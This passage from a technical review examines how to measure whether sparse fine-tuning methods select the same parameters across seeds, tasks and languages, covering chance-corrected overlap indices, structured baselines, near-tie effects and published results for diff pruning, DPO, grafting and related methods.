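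With more than two runs, one can average the corrected overlap over all pairs. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, compared 15 published measures of agreement and found that none had all five properties they considered essential, one of which was correction for chance. Their own measure works parameter by parameter:

Φ = 1 − (average of s_i²) / (m(1 − m))

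Here s_i² is the variance, across runs, of parameter i's entry in the mask (one or zero), and m is the average density. If every run selects the same parameters, the variances are all zero and Φ is 1. If the runs choose at random, the expected average variance is m(1 − m), so Φ is about 0. When every run selects the same number of parameters, Φ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of runs.

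Nogueira and colleagues also derive a confidence interval for Φ, based on how much the runs differ from one another. The standard deviation of 92 in the BERT-large example describes random sets, so it does not indicate how much the overlap would change if someone trained another pair of models. Two runs give only one overlap, so they cannot show how much it varies, however many parameters the model has.

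### Sets of different sizes

If B is smaller than A, o_A can be at most |B|/|A|, however similar the runs are, because the two sets can share at most |B| parameters. The same limit applies to the Jaccard index. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on two datasets, where one run changed 36.7 percent of the parameters and the other 14.6 percent. At most 14.6/36.7, or about 40 percent, of the parameters changed in the first run could also have changed in the second.

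The two one-sided overlaps, 26.7 percent of the larger set and 67.1 percent of the smaller, differ because the sets differ in size. For the larger set, chance is 14.6 percent and the maximum is 39.8 percent, reached if it contains the whole smaller set, so Kuncheva's general formula gives (26.7 − 14.6)/(39.8 − 14.6) = 0.48. For the smaller set, chance is 36.7 percent and the maximum is 100 percent, which also gives 0.48.

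One drawback of dividing by the maximum is that a small set entirely inside a much larger one scores a perfect 1. Nogueira and colleagues criticize two earlier measures for giving a perfect score to sets that are not identical, and their own measure reaches 1 only when all the sets are the same. The better choice depends on whether a difference in size should count as disagreement. Either way, an overlap is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives both densities.

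### Baselines that respect structure

The baselines so far assume that every parameter is equally likely to be selected, but real methods may favour certain parts of a network whatever the task. Suppose that two runs on BERT-large each select 1.7 million parameters at random from the same tenth of the model, which contains 34 million. Each run selects 5 percent of the available parameters, so the expected overlap is also 5 percent. The expected overlap would be only 0.5 percent if the runs selected from the whole model, so measured against that baseline, the same result would look like ten times chance.

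The same calculation works for any division of the model into groups. If group g has n_g parameters, of which one run selects a_g and the other b_g, the matched chance overlap is

c = (1/|A|) · Σ_g (a_g · b_g / n_g)

This can replace the simple chance value in the corrected index. Its effect depends on how concentrated the selections are. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning almost never changed layer normalization, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that it seldom changed the token embeddings. But if two runs avoid the same tenth of a model and choose at random from the rest, chance overlap rises only from 0.5 to 0.56 percent.

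Researchers can also estimate a matched baseline by shuffling. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) introduced a procedure that keeps the number of selected weights in each layer but randomizes their positions within it. For example, *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021) explains that if a mask removes 20 percent of the weights in one layer and 30 percent in the next, the shuffled mask removes the same percentages. Both papers use shuffling to test whether the exact positions matter for accuracy. To get a baseline for overlap, one would shuffle one run's mask many times and average its overlap with the other run's mask.

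Calculating chance overlap layer by layer may still be too coarse. Zhu and colleagues calculated it separately for each weight matrix, but their maps show that changes also form stripes along particular rows or columns within a matrix. Suppose two runs each select 5 percent of a matrix, choosing at random from the same tenth of its rows. Each run then selects half of the weights in those rows, so the two share about 50 percent of their selections, while the chance baseline for the whole matrix is 5 percent.

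The size of the pretrained weights can have a similar effect, partly because a small change is more likely to register in a small weight than in a large one when weights are stored at low precision (*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, 2026). Researchers could account for this by grouping each matrix's weights into narrow bands by pretrained size and shuffling the mask only within each band. The rule that selects the largest pretrained weights produces the same mask for every task, and with narrow enough bands its matched baseline would also be close to 100 percent.

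Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how much a stricter baseline can matter. They extracted circuits from small models trained to choose the next step of a proof, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections in each. The Jaccard index between a dense model and one with 75 percent of its weights fixed at zero was 0.163. Random draws that favoured high-scoring groups, as the models did, gave 0.155, so there was little sign of agreement beyond this baseline. When they extracted circuits twice from the same model, the index was between 0.78 and 0.80, but random sets of matching size gave 0.75 to 0.77. Baselines can be this high when there are few candidates. For example, two random choices of ten items from twelve have an average Jaccard index of about 0.7.

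If two runs favour the same rows, their overlap can exceed chance across the whole model but fall to chance level under a baseline that matches the number of weights each run selects per row. The agreement on rows is still real, but within those rows the runs select the same weights no more often than chance would predict. Reporting several baselines, from the whole model down to narrow groups, helps show where the excess overlap disappears.

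### Cut-offs and near-ties

When a method selects parameters that score above a cut-off, a small difference in a parameter's score between runs can change whether it is selected. Two runs can therefore produce very similar scores but quite different masks.

Suppose the scores in each of two runs follow a normal distribution, the correlation between the runs is 0.9, and each run selects the top 0.5 percent. The cut-off is then 2.58 standard deviations above the mean. A parameter exactly at the cut-off in the first run has an expected score of 0.9 × 2.58 = 2.32 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so it has only a 28 percent chance of being selected again. At 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, the chance is 91 percent. But most selected parameters are close to the cut-off, so the two runs share only about 51 percent of their selections.

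With the same scores and a density of 10 percent, the overlap would be about 69 percent. Correcting for chance reduces this to 66 percent and leaves the figure for 0.5 percent density almost unchanged, so a gap remains between the two densities. A method that selects fewer parameters can therefore appear less stable than another even if its scores are just as reproducible. Comparisons between methods should use the same density or show overlap over a range of densities.

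The two seeds in *MechSparse* gave different selections of attention heads near the cut-off. Their component scores had a correlation of 0.999, but the selected heads had a Jaccard index of only 0.560. A few components with very high scores can push a correlation close to 1 even if those in the middle change rank.

Exact ties can have the opposite effect and create false agreement. Sheng and Fu ranked attention heads by the number of connections through them, and many heads had the same count. When the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, the top ten from the two models had a Jaccard index of 0.666. Breaking ties at random reduced it to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed. The same could happen in sparse fine-tuning if a method must select more parameters than have non-zero scores and fills the remaining places in a fixed order.

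When researchers identify changed parameters after training, the tolerance they choose determines how large a change must be to count. For one model with 7 billion parameters, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 4 percent of the parameters had changed by more than 10⁻⁵, but 28 percent had changed by more than 10⁻⁸. The overlap expected by chance with another set of the same size would also rise from 4 to 28 percent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) used a much higher tolerance, one percent of the standard deviation of the pretrained weights in the same matrix, and found that no weights exceeded it. It recommends ranking the weights by how much they changed and selecting a fixed percentage from the top instead. This guarantees a set to compare, but parameters near the cut-off can still move in and out of it.

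### Weights, rows, matrices and layers

Agreement between masks nearly always looks higher when it is measured in larger units, such as rows, that count as selected if they contain at least one selected weight. For example, if two random masks each select 0.5 percent of the weights in a model whose matrices have rows of 1,024 weights, an average row contains about five selected weights in each mask, so nearly every row counts as selected in both.

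| Unit compared | Share of units selected by each random mask | Jaccard index between the masks |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | 0.5% | 0.0025 |
| Row of 1,024 weights | 99.4% | 0.99 |
| Matrix | 100% | 1 |
| Layer | 100% | 1 |

Two unrelated masks therefore agree almost perfectly when compared by row. Comparing the number of selected weights in each unit is more informative, but it can also mislead. If two runs each spread their selections evenly over all layers, their counts will match even if they choose unrelated weights within each layer.

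*Sparsity Curse* found a contrast of this kind in models trained with reinforcement learning. The size of the update was fairly steady across the middle layers, but the updates of two models at the same layer were nearly orthogonal (their cosine similarity was close to zero). Cosine similarity depends on the sign and size of each change as well as its position, so it does not measure the overlap of masks. For example, the difference vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though both runs changed the same two parameters.

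Each kind of unit also needs its own baseline. The model in *MechSparse* has 1,152 attention heads but only 36 feed-forward blocks. *MechSparse* compared one of its masks with random selections and found a Jaccard index of 0.05 for heads and 0.34 for blocks. The agreement between seeds, 0.560 for heads and 0.967 for blocks, has to be compared with these baselines.

### The seed control

Comparisons between tasks need a seed control as well as a chance baseline, because even runs on the same task may select different parameters. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) describes a pruning experiment that trained a five-layer image classifier repeatedly from the same starting weights, changing only the order of the data. Some weights survived pruning in only some runs, so a method is better described by the probability that it selects each parameter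 than by any single mask.

The following overlaps are invented for illustration. Each run selects 0.5 percent of the model, so chance overlap is 0.5 percent.

| Runs compared (all with different seeds) | One-sided overlap (invented) |
|---|---|
| Film reviews and film reviews | 30% |
| Sentence inference and sentence inference | 30% |
| Finding names and finding names | 30% |
| Film reviews and sentence inference | 28% |
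| Film reviews and finding names | 6% |

The overlap between film reviews and sentence inference is 28 percent, which is 56 times the chance level. The other 72 percent of each set differs, but the seed control shows that almost all of this difference would appear without any change of task. Without the first three rows, the same overlap could be taken as evidence either that the tasks share a set of parameters or that each has its own. Film reviews and finding names also overlap, at 12 times the chance level, but here the change of task removes most of the agreement found between repeated runs.

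Selection probabilities show why this comparison works. Let a_i be the probability, over seeds, that a run on task A selects parameter i, and b_i the same probability for task B, and let every run select k parameters. Two independent runs on task A are expected to share Σ a_i² parameters, two on task B Σ b_i², and one on each Σ a_i·b_i. Writing o_AA, o_BB and o_AB for the expected one-sided overlaps,

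(o_AA + o_BB)/2 − o_AB = Σ_i (a_i − b_i)² / 2k

The right-hand side is zero only if every parameter has the same probability of selection under both tasks. The left-hand side is the average seed control minus the overlap between tasks. In the invented example, it is 2 percentage points for film reviews and sentence inference and 24 for film reviews and finding names, and it would be 30 if no parameter were ever selected under both tasks.

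This formula assumes that runs are independent, so comparisons between tasks should use different seeds, just as comparisons within a task do. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) searched for masks associated with three collections of facts, using three seeds for each. It reports Jaccard indices between seeds for the same facts and between collections for the same seed. But runs that share a seed may share some of their noise. In diff pruning, for example, one seed could give the same parameter the same random gate values on two tasks, and so raise the overlap between them.

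The number of runs limits how firm the conclusion can be. Five seeds for each of two tasks give 10 pairs within each task and 25 between them, but these pairs are not independent because each run appears in several. One solution is to reassign the task labels to whole runs and check how often the relabelled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.8 percent. With two runs per task there are only three possible splits, so even a perfect separation could arise by chance one time in three.

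Changing the task also changes the training examples, and often the learning rate or number of training steps. The seed control holds all of these fixed, so part of any gap between overlap across seeds and overlap across tasks may come from the examples or the settings. Researchers can measure the effect of the examples by training on two non-overlapping halves of one task's data, and remove the effect of the settings by using the same settings for every task.

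## What repeated runs on the same task show

Few researchers have published comparisons of sparse fine-tuning runs that differ only in random seed. No one appears to have reported how many individual parameters two such runs both select with diff pruning, FISH Mask or lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning. Existing studies compare whole layers or components, much larger sets of selected parameters, or masks that serve another purpose.

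### Diff pruning: five runs compared by layer

Guo and colleagues ran diff pruning five times on SST-2, the film-review task, at a density of 0.5 percent. For each run, they charted the share of the changed parameters in each layer. They describe clear variation between the runs but also some consistency. For example, the first layer had considerably more of the changed parameters than the other layers in all five runs. They accept that randomness causes some of the differences between the layer charts of different tasks.

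The comparison covers one task and includes no numerical measure of agreement. It also shows almost nothing about whether runs choose the same individual weights, because runs with identical layer charts could share all of their selected parameters or very few. A layer of BERT-large has about 12.6 million parameters. If every run put 15 percent of its 1.7 million changes in the first layer, spread the rest evenly over the other 23, and chose at random within each layer, the layer charts would be identical. But any two runs would share only about 0.7 percent of their selected parameters, compared with 0.5 percent for random masks.

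Part of the variation between runs could come from the structured variant's shared gates, which left more groups unchanged on SST-2 than on any other task. However, Guo and colleagues do not state which variant they used for the five runs. Diff pruning stores the position of every change, so the five difference vectors were enough to calculate the weight-level overlap for each of the ten pairs of runs.

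### Preference training: two seeds compared weight by weight

Mukherjee and colleagues made the most direct comparison of two seeds. They took Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter language model already fine-tuned on example answers, and trained it twice with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both runs used the same data for one pass, with seeds 42 and 123. Each run changed 36.7 percent of the parameters by more than 10⁻⁵. Of the parameters that changed in one run, 60.5 percent also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7 percent expected by chance.

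Of all the model's parameters, 22 percent changed in both runs, 29 percent in only one and 49 percent in neither. Corrected for chance, the overlap is (60.5 − 36.7)/(100 − 36.7) = 0.38, where 0 is the overlap expected between random sets and 1 means the sets are identical.

The seed controlled fewer sources of randomness here than in the methods that fine-tune BERT. DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so there is no sampling noise, and the model keeps its existing output layer. The runs probably differed mainly in the order of the examples, yet about two fifths of the parameters changed in each run were not changed in the other. Some parameters change during training and then return to their original values. In a run with PRIME, another reinforcement learning algorithm, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 20 percent of the parameters had changed by the end, while updates to a further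 8 percent had cancelled out. A different data order could change which parameters fall into each group.

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared two runs on different data, and two that differed in seed, data and algorithm. The table's last two columns give their overlaps corrected for chance. Kuncheva's index divides by the largest overlap that the set sizes allow, while Nogueira and colleagues' Φ counts a difference in size as disagreement.

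| What differed | Share of parameters changed in each run | One-sided overlaps | Chance overlaps | Kuncheva's index | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% | 0.47 | 0.30 |

### Does a new seed disturb the set less than new data?

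The runs on different data agree more than the runs with different seeds under Kuncheva's index, but much less under Φ. The two corrections differ here because the new data, a collection of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, led to far fewer changes.

A fairer comparison takes the run on the original data as a reference and measures what share of the parameters changed in each other run also changed in that one. The reference run changed 36.7 percent of the model, so an unrelated set of any size would share about 36.7 percent of its parameters with it. The share was 60.6 percent for the run with a new seed and 67.1 percent for the run on new data, so new data seems to disturb the set slightly less than a new seed does.

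But the smaller set should have a higher overlap anyway, since its parameters probably move easily and so tend to change in any run. The normal model used earlier for near-ties gives a rough estimate of this effect. In that model, the overlap between the two seeds corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 between the runs' scores. With the same correlation, about 74 percent of one run's top 14.6 percent would fall inside another run's top 36.7 percent. The observed 67.1 percent is somewhat lower, which suggests that new data changes which parameters are selected a little more than a new seed does, besides making the set smaller.

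This conclusion is tentative because parameter changes need not follow a normal distribution and each figure comes from a single pair of runs. One pass through a different dataset can also take a different number of training steps, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that more parameters change as training continues. A better test would use several seeds for each dataset, fix the number of steps, and compare equally large sets of the most-changed parameters.

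The comparison in which seed, data and algorithm all differ can't settle the question either. It starts from Eurus-2-7B-SFT and compares a DPO run with a published model trained with PRIME. Its index of 0.47 is higher than the 0.38 found when only the seed changes, but the base model and set sizes are different, and no comparison on Eurus changes only the seed.

Seed agreement probably also depends on the training method. Yu, Ma and colleagues (*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token (a word or part of a word). They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model once on each of two collections of problems, with the same teacher. Each run changed about 30 percent of the parameters, and about 72 percent of those were the same in both runs, giving a Kuncheva index of 0.60.

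Yu and colleagues did not report a seed comparison for this setup, but the earlier formula for selection probabilities gives an approximate lower limit on the overlap between seeds. If runs are independent and select equally many parameters, the expected overlap between runs on the same dataset, averaged over the two datasets, is at least the expected overlap between runs on different datasets. The overlap between seeds should therefore be about 72 percent or higher, although this estimate depends on one pair of runs. That is well above the 60.5 percent for DPO on Tulu, even though chance overlap is lower in this setup, so the Tulu figure can't serve as a seed control for other models or training methods.

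### From 37 percent of the parameters to half a percent

The parameter sets in the Tulu seed comparison are about 73 times as dense as diff pruning's masks, and they come from training that did not limit how many parameters could change. Their 60.5 percent overlap is therefore weak evidence of how much two diff pruning runs would overlap.

Under the same normal model, a correlation of 0.57 implies that two runs that each select the top 0.5 percent of parameters would share about 13 percent of their selections. This is 26 times the overlap expected by chance. The actual overlap for diff pruning could be higher or lower, because its gate noise and penalty also affect which parameters it selects.

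### The same figures in a second paper

Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, may not independently confirm the Tulu result. All six overlaps match those of Mukherjee and colleagues to a tenth of a percentage point, and the seeds are the same, 42 and 123. Many of the test scores are also the same, such as the rise from 69.8 to 72.2 percent on mathematics problems when only the changed parameters are trained. Balashov does not cite Mukherjee and colleagues, and for the overlaps he cites a 2022 paper on LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the model's own parameters.

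In its comparison of two datasets, Balashov's paper also swaps the densities reported by Mukherjee and colleagues. It gives a density of 14.6 percent for the run with 26.7 percent overlap and 36.7 percent for the run with 67.1 percent overlap. Multiplying each run's overlap by its density should give the same shared fraction of the model, but these figures give 3.9 percent and 24.6 percent. With the original densities, both results are 9.8 percent. Balashov also puts chance overlap between seeds at about 20 percent in the introduction but 36.7 percent in the results, and refers readers to an appendix for the training settings, although the paper has none.

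New training runs would not reproduce every overlap this exactly, so the two papers should count as one result rather than a finding and its replication.

### Learned masks at low density

The closest weight-level evidence at a density near diff pruning's comes from masks that remove weights instead of changing them. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* looked for weights that GPT-2 needs for a small collection of facts, such as that a cafe is a restaurant. Like diff pruning, its method learns a random gate for each weight and penalizes the number of weights selected. Setting the selected weights to zero should make the model lose the target facts but keep its other abilities. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the masks contained about 1.4 percent of the weights in the upper half of the network, the only ones eligible for selection.

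Masks for the same facts with different seeds had an average Jaccard index of only 3 to 4 percent, which means that two masks typically shared 6 to 8 percent of their weights. The index is about five times the roughly 0.7 percent expected from random masks of the same density. The masks also tended to be dense in the same places, the first and last of the eligible layers and certain attention heads. Different runs can therefore select weights in the same parts of the network while having few individual weights in common, and diff pruning's layer charts do not rule this out.

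Most of each mask's effect came from weights that at least one other seed had left out. The study measured the loss of facts by perplexity, which rises as the model gives the correct word a lower probability. Removing one seed's whole mask raised perplexity on the target facts by 379 on average. Removing only the weights common to all three seeds' masks raised it by 8, while removing every weight that appeared in at least one mask raised it by 1,984. The common weights made up only about 0.1 percent of the eligible ones, so their small effect is not surprising.

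When the method selected neurons instead of weights, the Jaccard index between seeds rose to 34–44 percent. The study attributes this partly to the higher density of the neuron masks, about 5 percent. But random masks of that density would have an index of only about 2.5 percent, so density explains very little of the increase. The neuron masks were also less precise, since removing the selected neurons damaged the model's knowledge of other facts.

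The gates follow a technique from *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), which found much higher agreement in small image classifiers. It trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and learned masks for ten random pairs of classes in each network. Repeated masks had a mean Jaccard index of 93 percent. That score is less impressive if the masks were dense, because random masks that each kept 90 percent of the weights would reach 82 percent.

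*Are Neural Nets Modular?* points out that if a network contains several sets of weights that can do the same job, different seeds will find different ones. It adds that dropout would encourage such redundancy, but its networks did not use dropout. BERT's pretraining did, so high agreement between seeds in these small networks is weak evidence that seeds would agree in BERT.

Pruning experiments on small image networks give results between these extremes. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) compared pruning masks from five runs in which part of the randomness was fixed. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the overlaps were mostly above the roughly 10 percent expected by chance but generally below 60 percent.

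### MechSparse: stable blocks and less stable heads

*MechSparse* (September 2026) tested the stability of a rule for choosing attention heads and feed-forward blocks in Ministral-8B, a 36-layer model. The task was to find names in Swahili text and list them in a fixed format. The rule scores each component using pairs of prompts that differ in one name. While the model runs on the altered prompt, the component's activity is replaced with its activity on the original prompt, and the score is how far this restores the original answer. The highest-scoring components receive small trainable matrices, within a limit of 0.25 percent of the model's parameters.

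The model stays frozen during scoring, so repeating the scoring with a second seed doesn't capture the randomness of training. This makes the test closer to repeating a Fisher score than to repeating diff pruning.

The two seeds' selections of blocks have a Jaccard index of 0.967. With only 36 blocks, this must be 29/30, so one seed selected 30 blocks and the other selected 29 of the same ones. Two random selections of these sizes would have an index of about 0.69, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks, though still far too close to be a coincidence. Such random selections would also have passed the minimum of 0.45 that *MechSparse* set in advance. The index of 0.34 between one of the paper's masks and a random selection is too low a baseline here, because that random selection appears to have contained only about a dozen blocks.

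The selections had much more room to disagree on heads, since there were 1,152 to choose from. If the two selections were equally large, their index of 0.560 means that they shared about 72 percent of their heads. *MechSparse* suggests that near-ties at the cut-off caused the disagreement. Checking whether the heads that appeared in only one selection had scores close to the cut-off would test this explanation.

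### FISH Mask, LT-SFT and Child-Tuning

For the remaining methods, FISH Masks, LT-SFT and Child-Tuning, there appears to be no published comparison of the parameters chosen with different seeds. Sung and colleagues compared the performance of FISH Masks over five seeds, but there appears to be no figure for how many parameters the masks share, and Ansell and colleagues' LT-SFT also lacks one. *Raise a Child in Large Language Model* (2021) introduced Child-Tuning, which can use Fisher information to choose which parameters to train for a task. The paper reports Jaccard indices between the sets for different tasks.

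How each method works suggests what a seed control might show. If the scoring examples and output layer were new, agreement between FISH Masks would depend on how many parameters have Fisher scores near the cut-off. In *MechSparse*, more than a quarter of the selected heads differed even though the head scores had a correlation of 0.999. LT-SFT ranks parameters by how far they moved in full training, so the Tulu runs are a closer analogy. But LT-SFT selects far fewer parameters, and the seed also affects the new output layer and dropout, so its masks could agree considerably less.

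The missing experiment would be quick for FISH Mask. Li and colleagues needed about 87 seconds to compute a mask for one GLUE task, so masks for ten seeds would take about 15 minutes and provide 45 pairs to compare. LT-SFT would take longer, but researchers would have to repeat only its first phase.

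## What comparisons between tasks and between languages show

Results from comparisons between tasks and between languages seem to conflict. In some studies, the selected sets of parameters overlap little, though similar tasks share more. In another, even very different image tasks share two thirds of their selected parameters. Lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning mostly selects different parameters for different languages. Almost none of this work measures the overlap between runs that differ only in random seed, so the reported overlaps have to be judged against what chance and the design of each method would produce.

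### Diff pruning's layer profiles

Guo and colleagues charted how diff pruning distributed its changes across the layers of BERT-large for eight GLUE tasks. The distribution varied by task, but it was similar within two pairs of tasks. One pair was QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, where it decides whether two questions have the same meaning. The other was MRPC, where it decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and STS-B, where it rates how similar two sentences are. Guo and colleagues suggest that QNLI and QQP both require the model to encode questions, while MRPC and STS-B both require it to compare meanings. On every task, very few of the changes were in the embedding layer.

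The training settings offer another explanation. The tuned learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for QNLI and QQP, but not for any of the other six tasks. MRPC and STS-B both have fewer than 6,000 training examples. Three passes through MRPC in batches of eight take about 1,400 training steps, whereas three passes through QQP take about 136,000, so the penalty has far more steps in which to close gates.

The structured variant's results fit this second explanation. It left 13.2 percent of parameter groups unchanged on MRPC, 12.2 percent on STS-B and 12.7 percent on RTE, all of which have small training sets. On MNLI, an inference task like RTE, it left 28.8 percent unchanged. Task content and training length could both affect the profiles, and separating their effects would require runs with equal numbers of examples and the same settings.

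The five SST-2 runs serve as a rough control for the effect of the random seed, but without a numerical measure of agreement, it is unclear whether the results for QNLI and QQP are as similar as those from two runs of one task. Guo and colleagues did not compare individual weights between tasks.

*Raise a Child in Large Language Model* compares Child-Tuning's Fisher masks across tasks at the level of individual parameters. Masks for similar tasks, such as QNLI and MNLI, tended to overlap more. The mask for SST-2, a sentiment task, overlapped less with those for most other tasks, but more with the mask for CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The two tasks require different skills, but both give the model one sentence at a time, while most GLUE tasks give it two. A mask may therefore depend on the input format as well as the skill. This comparison has no published seed control.

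### Regions found after training

Grafting looks for a task's parameters in a model that has already been fine-tuned. Panigrahi and colleagues hold both the pretrained and the fine-tuned values fixed and train only the mask that decides which of the two values each parameter takes. They write the mask as

γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S)

where γ_base is a starting mask and S contains one trainable number for each parameter. At first σ(S) is close to zero everywhere, so γ is almost the same as γ_base. Raising a parameter's entry in S adds the parameter to the mask if the starting mask left it out, and removes it otherwise. One hundred gradient steps then adjust S to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. Panigrahi and colleagues call the resulting set a grafting region.

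For models trained on a single task, the starting mask contained the 0.001 percent of parameters (about 850) that had moved furthest in fine-tuning. At low densities, grafting only the parameters that had moved furthest worked much worse than grafting a learned region. The final regions contained at most 0.01 percent of the parameters. With 4,096 training examples per class, the average score on single-sentence tasks fell only from 92.0 for the fine-tuned models to 91.3 for the grafted ones. On two-sentence tasks it fell from 84.3 to 80.9.

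To compare tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues trained one RoBERTa-base model on eight datasets together, then learned a separate region for each dataset, this time starting from an empty mask. The table gives the overlaps for five of the 28 dataset pairs, with Jaccard indices calculated from the one-sided overlaps.

| Datasets | Share of the larger region | Share of the smaller region | Jaccard index |
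|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and CR (film reviews and product reviews) | 31% | 43% | 0.22 |
| SNLI and MNLI (both sentence inference) | 35% | 39% | 0.23 |
| QNLI and QQP (both contain questions) | 22% | 36% | 0.16 |
| MRPC and QQP (both paraphrase) | 14% | 31% | 0.11 |
| QNLI and AG News (questions and news topics) | 10% | 16% | 0.07 |

Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that the regions overlap very little and that similar tasks overlap slightly more. The two pairs they single out, the review datasets and the inference datasets, have the highest Jaccard indices of the 28 pairs. Among the other pairs, overlap follows task similarity less closely. QQP's region overlaps more with QNLI's than with that of MRPC, the other paraphrase dataset. MRPC's region also has a higher Jaccard index with QNLI's (0.13) than with QQP's, partly because QQP's region is less than half the size of MRPC's.

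Whether these overlaps count as small depends on the baseline. Two regions that each contained a random 0.01 percent of the model's parameters would share about 0.01 percent of their own parameters, so even a 10 percent overlap is about a thousand times the chance level. A fair baseline would be higher, because the regions are concentrated in certain parts of the network. In single-task models, most of the regions' parameters were in the attention layers' value matrices, the first matrix of each feed-forward block, and layer normalization.

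Layer normalization affects the baseline most because it has so few parameters, about 37,000 across the 12 layers of RoBERTa-base. Suppose two regions each contain 8,000 parameters and each draws half of them at random from layer normalization. On average, they would share 4,000 × 4,000 / 37,000, or about 430 parameters, which is 5 percent of each region. If all 8,000 came from layer normalization, the expected overlap would be 22 percent. A bias toward these parameters could explain much of the overlap between unrelated tasks, but is less likely to explain the 31 to 43 percent shared by the review datasets.

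The amount of overlap also depends partly on how the search is set up. When every task's search began from the same set of most-changed parameters instead of an empty mask, the regions overlapped more because they retained some of the same starting parameters. The regions also overlapped little when Panigrahi and colleagues trained the shared model with AdamW instead of plain stochastic gradient descent.

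This experiment has no seed control. Panigrahi and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning seed at 0, and all eight regions come from the same trained model, so separate fine-tuning runs can't explain the differences between regions. But searching again for the same task's region might still give a different result. They mention that regions found with different training sets for the same task overlap heavily, but give no figure. If that overlap is far above 40 percent, the regions do differ by task. Repeating the search for each task on the same trained model would provide a control and take little computation.

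Overlap between regions was also an unreliable guide to whether one task's region helped with another. About 14 percent of MRPC's region lies in QQP's and 11 percent in AG News's. But grafting the AG News region produced 68 percent of the gain on MRPC that came from full training on all eight datasets, while grafting the QQP region left the model worse at MRPC than the pretrained model. MRPC's sentences also come from news stories, so the shared subject may have helped.

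The selection method can matter more than the task. Panigrahi and colleagues compared grafting regions from single-task models with FISH Masks for the same tasks. At a density of 0.01 percent, the average Jaccard index was between 0.08 and 0.11 on the four datasets. The two methods' selections for SST-2 had an index of 0.09, compared with 0.22 between the SST-2 and CR regions in the shared model. Copying fine-tuned values into the FISH Mask's positions also worked poorly on some tasks. On QNLI, the grafted model scored 65.1 percent with the FISH Mask and 84.7 percent with the learned region. A FISH Mask selects parameters for a new training run, and these need not be the ones that ordinary fine-tuning relied on.

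### Two thirds in common between image tasks

*Gradient-based Parameter Selection for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of image models, found much higher overlap between tasks. Its method calculates the gradient of a loss with respect to every weight. For each neuron, a unit that combines many weighted inputs, it keeps the K incoming weights with the largest gradients. For most tasks K is 1. The loss compares the network's internal representations directly, and is low when images of the same class have similar representations and images of different classes do not. This selection doesn't use the new output layer, so that layer's starting values cannot affect the mask, whereas they can with FISH Mask.

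Zhang and colleagues compared the positions selected for six tasks in ViT-B/16, an image model with about 86 million parameters. Two tasks used everyday photographs, two used satellite or aerial images, and two used computer-generated scenes. They compared the two tasks within each group, and also one task from each group. About two thirds of the selected parameters were shared and one third was specific to a task, despite the differences between the kinds of image. They attribute this to their selection rule, which distributes the parameters evenly over the network, and to tasks tending to share parameters in early layers.

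The selection rule spreads the selected weights evenly across neurons. This ensures that the tasks change the same neurons, but it can't by itself produce so much overlap in the weights within them. Most neurons in ViT-B/16 have 768 incoming weights, so selecting one per neuron at random for each of two tasks would give the same weight in only about 0.13 percent of neurons.

The number of trained parameters suggests another explanation. ViT-B/16 has about 83,000 neurons in its transformer layers, so selecting one weight per neuron should give about 83,000 parameters. But Zhang and colleagues list about 200,000 trained parameters for tasks that use this setting and have ten or fewer classes, and the new output layer accounts for fewer than 8,000 of them. The model has about 121,000 biases and normalization parameters, which would roughly account for the rest.

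If every task trains these parameters and the comparison counts them, about 60 percent of each set is shared automatically. The total would then reach two thirds if the tasks agreed on only about 18 percent of the selected weights. That would still be more than a hundred times the chance level, but most of the selected weights would differ between tasks. Reporting the overlap for weights alone would show whether this is the case.

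Zhang and colleagues ran some of their experiments with three seeds and found that accuracy varied little, but they did not report how much the masks from different seeds overlapped. Because their method selects parameters before training and without using the output layer, masks for the same task could be very similar across seeds. If so, an overlap of two thirds across tasks would still be consistent with real differences between the tasks.

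The selection rule used by Zhang and colleagues also affects which layers appear in the comparison. When they selected parameters by neuron, the distribution over layers was the same for every task, so similar layer profiles would not indicate whether the tasks use similar parts of the network. When they instead took the one percent of parameters with the largest gradients in the whole network, most came from the last two of its 12 blocks.

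### Parameters that matter little to any task

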